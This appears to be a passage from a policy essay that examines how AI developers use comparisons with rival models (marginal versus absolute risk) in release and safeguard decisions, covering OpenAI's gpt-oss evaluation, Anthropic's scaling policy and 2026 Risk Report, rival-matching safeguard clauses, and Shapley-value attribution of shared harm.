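A fixed baseline prevents this. If the limit were 25 points above the result with no AI, D's model would fail. But D would be blocked for a total that came mostly from other developers, and C's model would still be on sale at 34%. A fixed limit can show that the total is too high, but one company complying won't reduce it. Reporting both figures at least lets readers see the total and the developer's own contribution.

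### OpenAI's gpt-oss release

OpenAI used rivals' models as a baseline when it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, on 5 August 2025. Attackers can modify such a model, and its developer can't withdraw it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company therefore investigated whether attackers could modify the model to reach "High" capability, as defined in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. In biology, High means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

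To assess absolute risk, OpenAI fine-tuned a version of gpt-oss to estimate its worst case, and concluded that even this version stayed below High. To assess marginal risk, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compares gpt-oss with three open-weight rivals (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking). Across four biology tests, the fine-tuned version was level with Kimi K2 on one, differed from all three rivals by no more than noise on another, was slightly ahead of DeepSeek's model on a third, and was clearly ahead of every rival on the fourth.

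The researchers did not fine-tune the rivals, so this comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added. When they compared the ordinary gpt-oss with the rivals, all without web browsing, at least one rival scored at or near its level on most tests. The model card's answer to the question about open models was "no". Wallace and colleagues were slightly more guarded, and thought the release might contribute a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

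The baseline changed while OpenAI was doing this work. At first, OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model. SecureBio, a non-profit that OpenAI brought in as an outside assessor, found the fine-tuned gpt-oss about 3 to 5 points better than that model on average. Then Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI found in its own follow-up tests that they were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss, which strengthened the case for "no" even though gpt-oss had not become any safer.

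METR reviewed how OpenAI had estimated the worst case and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. It judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the six urgent ones. In the other, METR had asked for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them or its reasoning for them. The criteria matter because OpenAI had rated an earlier model, o3, below High even though it beat the expert baselines on three of four biology tests. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve its published account, and it did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

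Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, agreed that gpt-oss was not much better than other open models at biological tasks, but estimated that its release would cause perhaps 2,000 deaths from bioterrorism on average across all possible outcomes. The estimate accounted for other developers and would have been higher if OpenAI had been the only one.

A release that raised the chance of an attack killing 20 million people by one in 10,000 would add 2,000 expected deaths, but no benchmark could detect a change that small. A finding that a model "does not significantly advance the frontier" of capability therefore doesn't show that the expected harm from releasing it is small.

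Greenblatt still tentatively supported the release, expecting it to prevent more deaths than it caused in the long run. The figure of 2,000 is a rough personal judgement. Other commentators thought gpt-oss was much weaker than its benchmark scores suggested and posed almost no risk, or that written tests are a poor measure of whether someone could do the laboratory work.

### Two rules that need opposite findings

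OpenAI's assessment covered one release. Anthropic's policy sets out in advance how comparisons with rivals affect its decisions. Two of the policy's provisions have opposite effects.

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic must meet extra requirements if it thinks the risk from AI across the industry is high but wants to go ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk. The company must include a competitive landscape analysis in its periodic Risk Report, describing what it knows about how its current and future models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors. It must also explain how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant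 to hold the company to its mission, must explicitly approve the report, in addition to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy.

The other provision applies if Anthropic is in the lead. If it has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A highly capable model is one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that arrives as the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because AI is automating the research.

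Both provisions depend on how far Anthropic is ahead of its rivals.

| What Anthropic finds | Argument that its model adds little | Promise to delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals have an equal model | strong | does not apply |
| The size of the lead is unclear | open to dispute | does not apply |
| Clear evidence of a long lead | weak | applies |

The middle row is the most likely one. Epoch AI's index put Claude Mythos Preview three to four months ahead of GPT-5.5 in computer security, but the margin of error may have run from no lead to ten months. A similar estimate for automated research would hardly be clear evidence that no rival was close, so Anthropic would not have to delay. It also would not show that rivals already had an equal model, but the policy sets no comparable standard of evidence for the marginal-risk argument. It requires only that the argument be explained and approved. Doubt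 about rivals therefore tends to favour release.

The promise to delay also depends on what competitors will "soon" develop, and nobody can observe this forward-looking lag in time. Rivals' unreleased models make clear evidence of a lead even harder to find. Anthropic acknowledges that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether one of these scenarios applies, and says it may pause in other circumstances too.

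### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, considers both absolute risk and the marginal risk given that other developers exist, according to thezvi. It rates the absolute risk from misaligned models as low, up from very low in the previous report, and biological risk as low but not negligible. It also rates the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction than before, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document.

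With ratings like these, Anthropic has less need to argue that rivals' models are just as dangerous. But the report discusses how the company speeds up AI development elsewhere, a part of marginal risk that comparisons of test scores leave out. Other developers train on Claude's answers and use Claude in their own work. Anthropic's research spreads, and its commercial success attracts investment to the field. The company also lists benefits, such as Project Glasswing, its support for safety legislation and the information it publishes, and concludes that continuing to develop AI passes a cost-benefit test.

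thezvi doubts that Anthropic can judge this objectively, and would be inclined to call the risk from misaligned models medium. The report also shows why the choice between absolute and marginal risk matters less when absolute risk is low. If Anthropic's ratings are right, it can justify its models without mentioning rivals. If thezvi is right, it may need the marginal-risk argument, and with it the approval of the board and the trust.

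The promise to delay did not apply in August, because Anthropic judged that its models could not yet replace its research staff. Even Model 2 scored 62.8% on the company's test of this ability, well below the score of about 85% that Anthropic thinks a full replacement would get. Under the policy, a lead creates no duty to delay until the model is also highly capable, although one observer told Axios that it would be notable if other companies slowed down while Anthropic, "essentially in the lead", did not.

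### Lowering safeguards to match a rival

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a related clause about how strong a model's safeguards must be. The April 2025 version, as quoted by GovAI, allows OpenAI to reduce the safeguards it requires if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released or built a model with High or Critical capability (Critical is the level above High) without comparable protection. OpenAI must judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and must announce it publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

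Requiring OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's is a weak limit if the rival's are poor. For example, if the rival's safeguards stopped 60% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could weaken its own from stopping 95% to 61% and still meet the requirement. The condition about overall risk provides the real protection, but GovAI's main objection is that companies can't reliably check it.

To use the clause properly, OpenAI would have to establish what the rival's model can do, how good its safeguards are, and how much total risk would rise if OpenAI weakened its own. Companies find it hard to tell what even their own models can do. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. Safeguards are no easier to assess, and a company that overlooks a gap in its own could easily misjudge a rival's. Anthropic disclosed in its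 August report that for almost a year, conversations involving about 50,000 people working for a contractor had run without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. By thezvi's account, that came to 133 million exchanges.

Even if the comparison is correct, matching a rival's safeguards can add harm, because some harms grow with the number of users. Suppose a rival has 100 million users and its model gives seriously harmful health advice to 10 in every million, or 1,000 people. A more careful company has 300 million users, and its model gives such advice to 2 in every million, or 600 people. If the careful company lowers its safeguards to the rival's standard, its number rises from 600 to 3,000, and the total for both companies rises from 1,600 to 4,000.

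Deliberate misuse is different, because an attacker who can already use the rival's model may gain nothing from a second one. According to GovAI, this holds only if attackers know about the less protected model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. GovAI considers the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, because models with different strengths can do more harm in combination. For models that might escape human control, a second unsafe model could roughly double the risk.

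GovAI's other concern is that standards will erode. One careless company could lead the rest to weaken their safeguards all at once, or companies could weaken them gradually, each judging its own change to be small. GovAI finds it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulation also compares new systems with existing ones, but it requires a new system to be at least as safe as the current state of the art, so the baseline can only improve.

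### The case against pausing alone

Developers reply that strict rules for only one company may make the world less safe. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keeping its models' absolute risk acceptable whatever its competitors did. The current version separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. It says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

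This is a serious argument against a long unilateral halt. A company that stopped training new models for two years would probably lose customers, staff and access to the most capable systems, which safety researchers want to study. The argument is a much weaker reason to release a particular model or weaken its safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra and dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, yet both companies have remained at the frontier.

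The argument also relies on the company being more careful than those that would replace it, which every developer has a reason to believe about itself. If five companies all continue on these grounds, at most one of them can be the most careful. Anthropic would prefer outside bodies to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether that case is good enough. Such a rule would bind all the companies, so none would have to pause alone.

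### When two developers cause the same harm

Suppose companies A and B each release a model that enables the same kind of attack, and the attacks cause 100 units of harm. Either model alone would have been enough to enable all of that harm. Without A's release the harm would still be 100, so A's release made no difference, and by the same reasoning neither did B's. But if neither company had released its model, there would have been no harm. Philosophers call an outcome like this overdetermined.

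A release rule can fail if it considers each model's counterfactual impact separately. According to GovAI, a model reached the critical threshold in Meta's 2025 safety framework only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". If two developers used that test, and either one's model was enough to cause the catastrophe, neither model would reach the threshold, even though together they caused all the harm.

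Courts have faced the same problem. GovAI gives the example of a worker who is exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine owner can show that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure at their mine. Some legal systems still hold every owner liable, since otherwise nobody would be responsible.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the whole outcome among those who caused it. It imagines the companies joining one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each adds when it joins. For two companies,

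A's share = ½ × (harm with A alone) + ½ × (harm with both − harm with B alone)

A adds 100 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so its share is the average, 50. B's share is also 50.

The shares are unequal if one company releases earlier. Suppose the attacks cause 10 units of harm a month over ten months, company A releases at the start, and company B releases three months later. A's release alone would cause 100 units of harm, B's alone 70, and both together 100.

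| | Counterfactual effect | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 − 70 = 30 | ½ × 100 + ½ × 30 = 65 |
| B | 100 − 100 = 0 | ½ × 70 + ½ × 0 = 35 |
| Total | 30 | 100 |

The counterfactual effects leave 70 of the 100 units unassigned, while the Shapley shares account for all of them.

Shapley's method can also divide credit. In the earlier example, the best score was 148 and five developers then released models scoring 156, 157, 158, 159 and 160. Counterfactually, the top model added 1 point and the others added nothing, although together they added 12. Shapley's method splits the first 8 points equally among all five models, at 1.6 each. It splits the next point among the four best models, the tenth among the three best and the eleventh between the two best, and credits the last point to the top model alone. The top model's total is about 3.7 points, and the weakest model's is 1.6.

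Shapley shares depend on who counts as a cause, which the calculation itself can't determine. If the attacker is counted, since neither model would have done any harm without one, the attacker's share in the first case is about 67 units and the two companies get about 17 each.

Shapley shares are also a poor guide to a single decision. Suppose each release brings 20 units of benefit that the other would not. If B is certain to release, A's release adds 20 units of benefit and no harm. If A counted its 50-unit share of the harm against releasing, it would hold back, and the world would lose those 20 units of benefit without preventing any attacks.

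But each company's counterfactual effect depends on what the other does. These are the totals for the world, with harm subtracted from benefit.

| | B releases | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A releases | −60 | −80 |
| A holds back | −80 | 0 |

A improves the total by making the same choice it expects B to make, whether that is releasing or holding back. Two companies that reason correctly and care only about the total can therefore end up at −60 or 0, depending on what each expects the other to do.

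A conditional promise can help them reach 0, and Anthropic's policy contains one. It applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' precautions, and will delay its own models until it can. The promise depends on evidence about competitors' unreleased models and safeguards, which Anthropic can get only if those companies disclose it or let outsiders check.
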